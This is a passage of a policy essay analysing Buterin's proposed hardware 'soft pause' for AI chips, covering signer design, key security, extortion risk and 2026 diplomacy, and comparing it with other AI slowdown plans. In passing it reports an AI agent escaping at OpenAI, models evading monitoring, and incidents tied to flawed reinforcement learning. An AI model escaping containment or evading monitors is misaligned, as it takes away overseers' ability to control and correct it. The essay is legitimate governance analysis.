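All of these figures assume that the bodies fail independently, which is doubtful. International organizations share many member states and depend on a few governments for much of their money. A great power afraid of falling behind would pressure all the signers at once. The table includes a case with a 10% chance that such pressure captures every body together, while each body's total chance of capture stays at 30%. The last column covers the opposite danger, with each body having an independent 10% chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to stop the chips for selfish reasons.

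| Signatures needed | Accidental halt in a year | Pause fails, independent capture | Pause fails, shared pressure | Hostile halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 2.7% | 11% | 27% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.016% | 21.6% | 21% | 2.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 3.1% | 11% | 8% |

Shared pressure makes the 3-of-3 rule about four times as likely to fail but hardly changes the risk for 2-of-3. The bodies should also use different signing software, because if they all ran the same software, a fault with a one-in-10,000 chance each week would stop the world's chips about once in 200 years under any of these rules. The 4-of-5 rule looks best overall, but it needs five suitable bodies, and the world has not yet found three.

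### Which bodies could sign?

The proposal allows two of the three bodies to have military ties. The three could be, for example, NATO, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (a security group that includes China and Russia) and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Each body's internal voting rule would matter as much as the number of signatures. NATO decides by consensus. If its members had to approve every signature, any one of the 32 countries could stop the world's chips. If its staff signed automatically until the members agreed to stop, one country could block that agreement and keep NATO signing through a catastrophe.

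A workable arrangement might let the head of each body withhold its signature for a week or two, and require a vote of the body's members to withhold it for longer. This suits the short initial pause that weekly signatures allow, but it also gives one official a great deal of power during that time.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an international agreement built on a coalition led by the United States and China. It includes heavy verification because the two countries don't trust each other. For Buterin's scheme, this suggests one signer that Washington trusts, one that Beijing trusts, and one that is neutral. Either government could then stop both countries' chips without negotiating, which is an advantage because a frightened government could act immediately.

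In the bad case, neither great power is frightened enough to stop signing, and each might continue because it suspects the other of hiding chips without the lock. The neutral body would then have to stop the chips alone while both powers pressed it to sign. The chance of failure would be 30%, the chance that this one body fails, rather than 2.7%. Its independence therefore matters more than any other feature of the three signers. The United States also has more AI chips to lose than China, so it would give up more by joining.

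Other plans give the signers more discretion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a regulator or treaty body that licenses individual chips and can refuse to renew a licence if the chip moves to a prohibited country or the body no longer approves of its owner. This would be more useful for everyday enforcement, but it would also make the authority much more valuable to capture, since whoever controlled it could switch off a competitor's chips and leave their own running. Buterin's rule allows no individual exemptions, so a corrupt official could not sell them.

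### What the nuclear inspectors can and can't do

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for a body that oversees chip-making. The IAEA has existed since 1957, sends inspectors into nuclear plants in countries that distrust one another, and has staff who know how to handle secret information. It is probably the best precedent for inspecting locked chips.

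The International Atomic Energy Agency is a weaker precedent for stopping violations than for detecting them. In 1992 its inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea refused further inspections, and the agency reported it to the UN Security Council. North Korea expelled the remaining inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had found the discrepancy but had no way to shut the programme down. A body with a signing key would not have to wait for the Security Council, which is a point in favour of Buterin's design.

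The nuclear system also has the exemptions Buterin wanted to avoid. The treaty's five recognized nuclear powers choose which of their plants to open to inspectors, and other countries can take nuclear material out of inspection to fuel submarines. Those terms helped persuade powerful states to join. Buterin would rather limit everyone "on an equal footing", which is fairer, but it would be harder to get the states whose consent matters most to agree.

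The IAEA's governing board normally meets about five times a year. It would have to meet far more often, or delegate the decision, to supervise a weekly signature.

### How to look after a key

The internet already depends on a key that a single theft or accident could compromise. When someone types a web address, their computer looks it up in a global directory. A "root key" lets computers check that the directory's top level is genuine. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, has used this key since 2010 in ceremonies held about four times a year at two guarded sites, in California and Virginia. Volunteers from several countries hold the cards that activate the equipment. Each site has seven volunteers, and at least three must take part in a ceremony. ICANN broadcasts the ceremonies so that anyone can watch.

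ICANN has had to work around some odd problems with the ceremonies. In February 2020 it postponed one for a few days because a safe wouldn't open and a locksmith had to drill into it. That April, with the pandemic stopping travel, the staff produced nine months of signatures at once instead of the usual three.

Signing in advance makes sense for a directory that should never stop working, but it would be dangerous for a pause. Anyone who stole nine months of permissions could run chips for nine months after the bodies had decided to stop them. The chained permissions described earlier have the same weakness, because anyone who obtained a body's starting secret could work out ten years of that body's permissions.

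As with forgery, a thief who steals one body's key gains nothing as long as the other two refuse to sign. But after the theft, that body can no longer stop the chips by itself, and people might not notice until it tries.

Losing a key could do much more harm. If each body had a 0.5% chance each year of permanently losing its key, there would be a 14% chance of at least one such loss within ten years, which would permanently stop every locked chip in the world. Each body therefore needs backups. ICANN splits the means of recovering its key among seven people, any five of whom can restore it. A signing body could also keep the pieces in different countries. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that Buterin suggested something similar for AI models in November 2026, a "transparent sandbox" that physically splits a model's parameters across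 jurisdictions so that no organization controls them all.

ICANN has also faced political pressure. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's internet domains. ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the internet working. The refusal is good evidence that a technical body can decline to use its position against one country. But an organization with the same priorities might also keep signing during an emergency that called for a pause.

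### Could a signer hold the world to ransom?

A body that can stop the chips by itself can also threaten to do so and demand payment for its signature. Spending on AI chips and data centres comes to about $19 billion a week, so it could demand a very large sum. In the parliament of old Poland-Lithuania, any single deputy could end a session and cancel its work, and neighbouring powers bribed deputies to do so at little cost. Poland abolished the rule in 1791, shortly before those neighbours finished dividing up the country.

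An extortionist would have to make its demand openly, but someone could secretly bribe a signer to stop the chips and need nothing more from the signer afterwards. Anyone who knew a week in advance that the chips would stop could make a lot of money betting against chip companies' shares. A country with little AI compute might gain from a halt that mostly hurt its rivals.

The 4-of-5 rule helps here because a lone extortionist could not stop the chips. The other bodies could also agree in advance to replace any signer that attached conditions to its signature, but only if the chips accepted new keys. The designers might prefer to wire the keys in permanently, since a mechanism for replacing corrupt signers could also be used to remove honest ones.

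### How would the pause end?

Requiring all three bodies to agree makes a pause easy to start but hard to end, because any one of them can refuse to restart the chips. Suppose that after two years each has an independent 20% chance of refusing, whether out of caution, spite or a wish to keep its new importance. The chance that at least one refuses, and the pause continues, is 49%. It would be 10% if two signatures were enough, and less than 1% if one were enough.

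So the chips could become easier to restart over time. They would normally need three signatures, but two would be enough after a year without permission, and one after two years. Any one body could start a pause by withholding its signature, but at least two would have to support a second year, and all three anything longer. The chips would need a reliable measure of how much time had passed, which the signed dates described earlier could provide. After two years, a single captured body could end a pause that was still necessary, but Buterin never proposed a pause longer than that.

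Without a rule like this, the owners of several trillion dollars' worth of idle chips would have to trust three organizations to give up an extraordinary power on time. The owners would probably spend heavily to influence those organizations instead.

### Is the plan naive without an army behind it?

When Buterin published the proposal, a critic said that military enforcement clearly wasn't going to happen and that it was naive to expect a 90 to 99% cut in compute without it. In a reply relayed by Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin agreed that the task was daunting. But he thought nearly every plan for dealing with strong AI was hard, and this one less so because the hardware enforces it. He said governments would make the important decisions before the dangerous period began, and a country that wanted to cheat would have to make new chips, which would take months of preparation,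 rather than just flip some switches in secret.

This is a good answer for countries that buy their chips abroad, because they couldn't make new ones in time and removing the lock from thousands of existing chips would be slow. It is much less convincing for a country with its own chip factories, which could start making unlocked chips years before a pause or never agree to put the lock in. Such a country could also exempt its army by ordering chips without the lock, since the all-or-nothing signature only restricts chips that check for it.

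Cheating also brings the biggest advantage during a pause. If the world's compute started at the equivalent of 50 million H100s and kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would grow by about 80 million in the next year. A country that made 3% of those without the lock would have 2.4 million. After a 99% cut, everyone else would share 500,000. After a 90% cut, they would still have 5 million, so a small amount of cheating would help far less. The smaller cut is also easier to achieve and to defend politically.

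The other countries would have one non-military response. As soon as they discovered the cheating, the three bodies could sign again and restore everyone's chips within a week. That would erase the cheating country's lead, so a country that expected to be caught would have less reason to try. But carrying out this threat would end the pause, which might be very dangerous if the emergency was real.

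The proposal needs less force than a ban that police and soldiers would enforce building by building. The main chip-making countries would still have to agree beforehand and have some way to punish a country that backs out. Trade restrictions could be part of that punishment, since very few companies make the machines that produce advanced chips. Buterin observed in the same 2025 essay that the world is becoming less cooperative, which makes agreement harder to reach than when he thought of the proposal.

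### The argument over Nvidia's chips

The best evidence on whether rivals would trust a lock comes from the 2025 dispute between China and Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. China's internet regulator claimed the chip had a "backdoor", though it apparently contained no such lock. As support, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was ready.

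Nvidia responded with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), a post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. He denied that Nvidia's chips had any of these and argued that they never should. In his view, a kill switch in the hardware is a permanent flaw that the owner can't control and hackers will try to exploit. He accepted software that lets owners track or wipe their own devices, because they choose to use it.

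Part of Reber's objection doesn't apply to Buterin's lock, because he was mostly attacking secret features, and the pause hardware would be public, open to inspection and unable to single out one country's chips. But it would still take control away from the owner, and a flaw in it could still stop every chip at once. The world's leading AI chip company has publicly committed itself against such controls and would have to reverse its position to build the lock.

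Reber also brought up the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s for encrypting phone calls. Each chip had a key that would let officials with legal authority listen in. To reassure people, the government split every key between two agencies so that neither could use it alone. But both agencies belonged to the same government, and hardly anyone outside it wanted the chip. Formally separating Buterin's three bodies wouldn't be enough, because even people who suspect the worst would need to believe they were independent of one another.

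Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20. If suspicion of an imaginary kill switch helped push buyers towards Chinese chips, a real one would push them much harder, unless China had helped design it and held one of the keys.

Knowledge about broken cryptography raises a similar problem of trust. AI companies disclosed the weaknesses described earlier to the US government, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Because the affected systems were not named publicly, a signing body in Geneva or Beijing would have had to guess whether its keys were safe. It would also have relied on information from the companies whose chips it was supposed to be able to stop. The signers would need the right to learn of such discoveries as soon as any government did.

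### How close did the diplomacy of 2026 come?

Governments talked about controlling AI more in 2026 than ever before, and China's leaders were often the most enthusiastic in public. Xi Jinping called for a global governance effort in July (Irish Examiner, *Chinese president calls for global governance effort over AI*, 2026). In October his foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts...*, 2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency, and calling for rules that have not been written commits China to little. Still, a country that refused to discuss global rules would be very unlikely to accept a global signature.

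After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios described in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This was a modest step, but probably the most useful one for a pause. Signers would need that kind of information to know when to stop signing, but the channel doesn't let either side stop anything.

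The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump also said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. An American president who rejects global regulation seems unlikely to give three international bodies the power to stop American data centres, though a frightening incident might change his mind or his successor's.

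At the same gathering, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026)). He had met Xi the day before. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reports that Canada's account of that meeting promised closer cooperation but named no mechanism or timetable. It also reports that Carney proposed ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents.

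The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from the same month, was signed by six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits. The United States, China and Google, which designs its own AI chips, did not sign. A group like this could support a signing body but couldn't make the lock universal.

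António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, came closest to asking for a new institution. On 23 November he called for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). An independent overseer might eventually hold a key, but Guterres's call doesn't bind any government, and a framework for managing risks could easily consist only of reports and meetings.

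Buterin has become warier of politics. He has warned that big political campaigns about AI safety could end in authoritarian outcomes or a global backlash, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*. A campaign to create three bodies with power over the world's compute would be among the biggest of these.

Even if governments negotiated quickly, the signers might not be ready in time for the first locked chips. The IAEA opened in July 1957, three years and seven months after President Eisenhower proposed it. If governments met Guterres's deadline and then took as long to set up the signers, the signers would be ready in mid-2031. The first locked chips could be ready between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, and manufacturers need to know whose keys to put in them.

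Governments that haven't agreed on permanent keyholders could begin with temporary ones, who would later hand over by all signing a message. ICANN's experience suggests that even a friendly handover takes time. It first replaced its root key in October 2018, a year later than planned, because some networks weren't ready. The temporary keyholders would also have to be willing to leave, and governments would still have to agree on the permanent ones.

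## How does the soft pause differ from other plans to slow AI?

Buterin's soft pause would do nothing until an emergency, and would then stop almost every industrial AI chip in the world at once. Most other plans for slowing AI would start sooner and limit less. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to stop the construction of new AI data centres. Two groups of researchers have drafted international systems for limiting training, and a third group proposes capping the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits of their own. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips.

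| Plan | What it limits | Whom it binds | Who decides | How to check compliance | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft pause | All industrial-scale compute | Every owner of a locked chip | Any one of three international bodies | Chips check signatures, and inspectors check chips | When warning signs appear |
| Data-centre moratorium | New large AI data centres | Builders in the United States | Congress | Look at building sites | Once it becomes law |
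| Global compute regime | Training, chip production and sales | Chip makers and owners | A regulator or treaty body | Chip tracking, licences and limits inside chips | Once governments agree |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) agreement | Large training runs and dangerous research | Member countries | A coalition led by the US and China | Monitored data centres and inspections | Once governments agree |
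| Compute reallocation | The share of compute spent on capabilities research | AI companies | Companies, and later perhaps regulators | Audits of computer logs | As early as January 2027 |
| Waiting period | Use of new models to improve later ones | Frontier AI companies | Anthropic for itself, or an agency under a new law | Evaluators inside each company | Whenever a company trains a better model |
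| Perplexity limits | How well a model predicts text | Companies that join | The companies together | Not yet settled | Before people lose the ability to monitor models |
| Export controls | Chip sales to some countries | Sellers and foreign buyers | The US government | Audits, and perhaps location checks | Already in force |
| Aschenbrenner's plan | The number of chips China may run | China | The US government | Not yet settled | After the US gains a decisive lead |

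### Stopping new data centres

Sanders argued that data centres were powering an "unregulated sprint" to develop AI, and that a moratorium would give the public democratic control over AI's benefits and risks. Basu reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI Data* that Buterin disagreed in December 2025. He thought slowing AI down immediately would be less useful than building a "pause button" that could cut compute by 90 to 99% if the risks became more acute. He also wanted the debate to distinguish between huge data centres and small or decentralized ones.

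A moratorium on building data centers is much easier to impose than a soft pause. It requires no new chips and no agreement with China, and a large building site is hard to hide. Existing services would keep running. But a moratorium would take effect slowly. If it held the world's stock of compute at the equivalent of 50 million H100s for a year in which the stock would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold, the world would end the year with 62% less compute than it would have had. Getting 90% below the old trend would take 2.4 years. If only the United States stopped building, and half of the new chips would have gone there, the reduction after a year would be 31%. It would be smaller if companies took those chips abroad or put faster chips in their existing data centers.

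Buterin is right that a moratorium on construction wouldn't help in an emergency, because it takes no compute away from an AI that is already running. But his soft pause depends on a lock that probably couldn't cut compute by even 90% before mid-2030, whereas Congress could stop construction much sooner.

The two plans also conflict. Locked chips gradually become most of the world's stock because the stock is growing. If it stopped growing, and owners only replaced the 15% of chips they retired each year, unlocked chips would still make up a tenth of the total after 14 years. A government that wanted both policies could let companies keep building data centres for locked chips.

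### International limits on training

The plan most like Buterin's is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, in which Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose a "pause button". Theirs is meant to prevent anyone from training a dangerously powerful model. It combines limits on computation built into the chips, tracking of chips and their users, and legal controls, including licences and caps on chip production.

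A regulator that licensed chips individually would be a tempting target for capture, but it could stop one dangerous project without shutting off a hospital's chips. The soft pause would also let factories keep making chips while the existing ones were off, a weakness that the production caps would help with. In the worst case, available compute would jump 625-fold when a two-year, 99% cut ended.

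The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI would stop large training runs until developers could build superintelligence safely, however long that took. It would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in SB 1047. Governments would move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $560,000 at $35,000 each, so the agreement would affect many universities and small companies. But the low threshold would slow cheating, because 16 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to reach the training cap.

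Under this agreement people could keep using today's AI, and nobody would have to switch off 90% of the world's chips. It would ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The soft pause has no such ban, so better algorithms could eventually make up for the missing compute. But verifying that nobody is doing forbidden research is much harder than verifying that a chip is off. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for their agreement, and that new ways of developing AI could make it less effective.

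### Moving compute away from research

The compute reallocation plan is narrower. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They would begin with regular disclosures. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which type of chip and for how long. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

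In their example, the company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research and 19% in serving customers. If it limits all work that improves capabilities to 20%, the customers' share rises to 51%, and the share for safeguards and other research rises from 8% to 22%. A 15% cap would cut this company's capabilities research by about three-quarters, nearly as much as a 90% cut in all compute might. Customers would get better service under the cap, whereas they would lose nearly all of it under the 90% cut. The cap also fits Bostrom's idea of a pause much better than the 90% cut does, because safety researchers would have more machines for their experiments.

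Larsen and Dean's plan would require constant auditing of some of the most secret information AI companies have. Larsen and Dean admit that capabilities research is hard to define. Their plan would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also makes AI safer, but a company would have good reason to argue about each of the many edge cases. The weekly lock avoids these arguments because it doesn't depend on what a chip is computing.

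A cap on research also would not stop an AI that was already causing harm, because the chips that serve customers would stay on. A company could quickly return to its old allocation, which would increase its capabilities research about fourfold. But that jump is smaller than the tenfold or hundredfold one at the end of a soft pause, and the cap could start years before enough chips had the lock. Larsen and Dean want governments to use the extra year to negotiate something like the MIRI agreement.

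### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve AI more slowly so that their work on preventing risks can keep up. Many supporters of pacing think it important to distinguish it from pausing. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) compares pacing to "flattening the curve" in an epidemic: development would go faster when institutions can cope and slower when they can't. Leicht supports developing the idea but complains that nobody knows what it means in practice.

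In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He proposes that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Under his plan, the government could also block models that posed an unacceptable risk.

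His most distinctive proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly better model. During that time the company couldn't use the model to improve future ones, and an agency could make the wait much longer. This targets the feedback loop in which each AI helps build the next. Customers wouldn't have to wait, so the burden on everyone else would be small.

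The delay would be small too. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they are much shorter than Buterin's one or two years.

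Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei says the wait could get longer over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing down to 85. If the dangerous period lasted six more generations of models, as Häggström supposes, the waits would add up to 84 days. Lifland's estimate is lower, at two to four weeks, probably because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

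Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic also postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

Amodei is closer to Buterin on liability. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei opposes any weakening of existing liability law and says obeying a new safety law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Like Buterin, he doubts liability will be enough by itself. But he would add regulation now, while Buterin would add the hardware pause only if liability looked too weak.

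### OpenAI's limits on perplexity

OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits to what their models can do. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would base them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies could use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards. The usual definition is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

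where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and N is the number of words. (Models really predict "tokens", which are often pieces of words.) A model that always gave the right word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4. Better models score lower. Researchers call the logarithm of perplexity the "loss", and they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text.

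Pachocki published OpenAI's scores for this measure. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Developers would reach a limit set 0.1 below today's loss in less than eight months at the new rate, compared with four and a half years at the old one.

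Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would let developers pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough, and would base the first limit on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

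OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped, and says the pause had "a real competitive cost". That is a good reason for common rules, since a limit that bound everyone would protect careful companies from losing ground. The soft pause would do this more reliably, because it would stop competitors' locked chips whether or not their owners had promised anything.

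Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss alone because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for things like solving problems and writing good code. According to his figures, reported in 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

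Kaplan also expects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could spend the delay finding better ways to train. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

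His third objection is that a company could, with little effort, make its loss look worse without weakening its model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives some words a probability of zero. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but subtler ones would be harder to catch, and it may not always be clear what counts as cheating.

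The limit still has some use despite these serious problems. Ivanov finds in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight models with the same perplexity have improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, because it would create a standard that people could improve.

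### Limiting only the other side

Export controls have the advantage of already existing. The United States doesn't need China's permission to stop selling it chips, and the controls don't directly burden American users of AI. But they don't slow American companies. Buterin complains that they rest on trusting "our side, but not the other side", while a soft pause is supposed to work even if neither side trusts the other.

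Amodei would combine the two approaches, cooperating with China on safety while keeping the export controls. He argues that a lead over China gives American companies time to be careful. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, and the American lead is much shorter than that. On that view, export controls can make a short slowdown safer but can't replace an agreement.

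Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, would go further. As Buterin describes the plan, the United States should race to a decisive advantage and then more or less force China to accept a limit on how many machines it runs. Buterin would rather limit everyone equally. Aschenbrenner's plan avoids having to find three keyholders whom both governments trust, and the United States would have the power to enforce the deal. But the limits would come only after the most dangerous part of the race, and China would have every reason to speed up when it learned of the plan.

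Lifland would put the agreement first. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown for both countries. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. This pause could begin before any chip had a lock, but it would use up some of the American lead during the talks.

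## Is a global compute off switch compatible with decentralist principles?

Buterin's liability rule fits his philosophy fairly easily, because holding users liable first gives companies less reason to watch and restrict them. The off switch is harder to fit. Buterin defines d/acc as improving defence without giving central authorities more power, and he wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming the good guys are in charge. A switch that lets three organizations stop most of the world's AI chips seems to meet neither condition.

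But he also treats central control as a matter of degree. His extreme case is a hypothetical world where everyone wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads video and audio for machines to check. A much milder case is a biotech company that keeps its methods secret from the public. The switch falls between the two, and its exact position depends on how much its holders could do with it.

Buterin argues that the switch would bind everyone equally and that its holders couldn't exempt a favoured user. He says it would not apply to consumer devices, and that the weekly check would be too annoying for anyone to extend to them. He also argues that the switch would do little harm until someone used it.

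### Equal rules and unequal results

The rule is the same for everyone, since every locked chip needs the same permission to run. But once those chips stop, each country has only the compute that the lock doesn't cover, and some countries will have more of that than others. Suppose country A has 100 units of compute and country B has 20, with 2 of A's units and 5 of B's in chips without the lock. A pause would leave B with more working compute than A.

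| | Country A | Country B | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | 100 | 20 | A, by 5 to 1 |
| Locked chips off | 2 | 5 | B, by 2.5 to 1 |
| Locked chips slowed to a tenth | 11.8 | 6.5 | A, by 1.8 to 1 |

Country A would be foolish to accept the full stop unless it trusted the count of Country B's unlocked chips. Slowing the chips keeps A ahead but cuts total compute by 85%, compared with 94% for the full stop.

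The advantage could also outlast the pause. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. Suppose each country's rate of progress is proportional to the square of its AI's ability, and one country comes out of the pause 10% ahead. By the time the other country's AI is five times as capable as it was at the end of the pause, the lead has grown to 83%. By the time it is ten times as capable, the leader's AI is eleven times as capable as the other country's. Nobody knows whether AI will grow like this, but people who fear a runaway AI usually think it might, and they are also the most likely to want a pause.

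"On an equal footing" describes the rule well, but the outcome is equal only to the extent that the lock covers everyone's compute. This is still better than export controls or Aschenbrenner's plan, which are unequal by design.

### What could a bad keyholder do?

The best argument in the defence is that nobody can exempt a single user, as long as every chip accepts the same permission and the signers have to publish it. Buterin says elsewhere in the essay that central planning is dangerous because it gives control to elites who might abuse it. One of his remedies, for public funding, is "credible neutrality", which means roughly that people can see the rules don't favour anyone. The signers would be neutral in this way, while an agency that licensed chips one at a time could punish a critic or favour a national champion.

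Even the worst people in the world would gain much less power from holding the keys than from controlling the strongest AI. They could sign every week and keep AI running, which would leave everyone where they would have been without the switch. Or they could refuse to sign, and people would lose the use of AI, perhaps for a long time, but the keys wouldn't let anyone rule them or read their messages.

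The switch could still do harm, though. A government planning an invasion might stop the world's chips the week before if its neighbour's defences relied on AI in data centres and its own army relied on artillery. The switch treats all chip owners alike, but it hurts people who depend on chips more than people who don't.

The off switch also creates a target for attackers. Buterin wants public institutions to be decentralized both "architecturally and politically", meaning spread over many machines and controlled by many people. The locks would be spread over millions of chips, but under the 3-of-3 rule any one of three offices could stop all the chips, which nobody can do today. Under a 4-of-5 rule an attacker would need two offices, which is an improvement but not what most people would call decentralized.

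### Does the lock require surveillance?

The lock can work without any information about the chip's owner. In the simplest design, the chip receives a public broadcast and sends nothing back, so the signers never learn where it is or what it is doing. In this respect, the lock is nearly the opposite of the freedom tag.

The surveillance comes from the measures that support the lock. Governments need a register to find the older chips, and inspectors need to know which buildings to visit. Even the signed dates that stop owners from saving up old permissions would add to the surveillance. If every chip contacted the time services once a week, those services would gradually collect the network addresses of most of the world's AI data centres. Owners could hide their addresses by sending the messages through relays, but this would also hide them from inspectors, who would want them.

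A register of large data centres is not very intrusive, because a building that uses as much electricity as a city is hardly private. But the register could later expand to cover smaller amounts of compute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a list of possible AI governance measures in the newsletter *Import AI* that includes tracking consumer compute sales and using espionage to learn what private companies are doing. Nobody has adopted all of these measures, but people in the field already discuss monitoring consumer hardware.

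A fixed threshold would eventually cover ordinary people's computers, even if nobody set out to monitor them. MIRI's draft agreement would move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. That is equivalent to about 80 of today's best gaming cards, far more than any household has. If the cards got 40% faster every year, 15 would be enough to reach the threshold after five years, and three after ten. To keep households exempt, the people in charge would have to keep raising the threshold, and they would have a safety argument for not doing so.

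### The slope towards laptops

The same problem threatens the exemption for consumer devices. The proposal would lock industrial chips because a dangerous AI could run on them, and Buterin himself estimates that laptops will be able to run one about five years later.

Buterin answers that the pause is a stopgap, to be replaced by better defences before laptops can match the hardware it covers. This is consistent, but it commits him to giving up the switch when it stops working, whether or not the defences are ready. An organization that exists only to prevent a catastrophe would probably ask to extend the switch to laptops instead.

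He expects people to resist because going online for a signature every week is annoying, and there is some evidence for this. In June 2013 Microsoft announced that its Xbox One console would need to check in online every 24 hours. Players were furious, Sony promised that its rival console would have no such check, and Microsoft dropped the plan within two weeks. But those players could threaten to buy Sony's console instead, and a worldwide rule would leave people no such alternative. Subscribers to Microsoft's office software already accept an online check about once a month, and most never notice it.

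Hardware gives a better reason to think the scheme would not easily spread to laptops. A lock built into a chip can't be added to laptops people already own, so extending the scheme would take years of making and selling new ones, and the public would see it happening. A licence delivered through a software update lacks that protection, so the firmware stopgap carries a much greater risk of spreading to laptops than Buterin's original proposal.

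### A power that nobody has used yet

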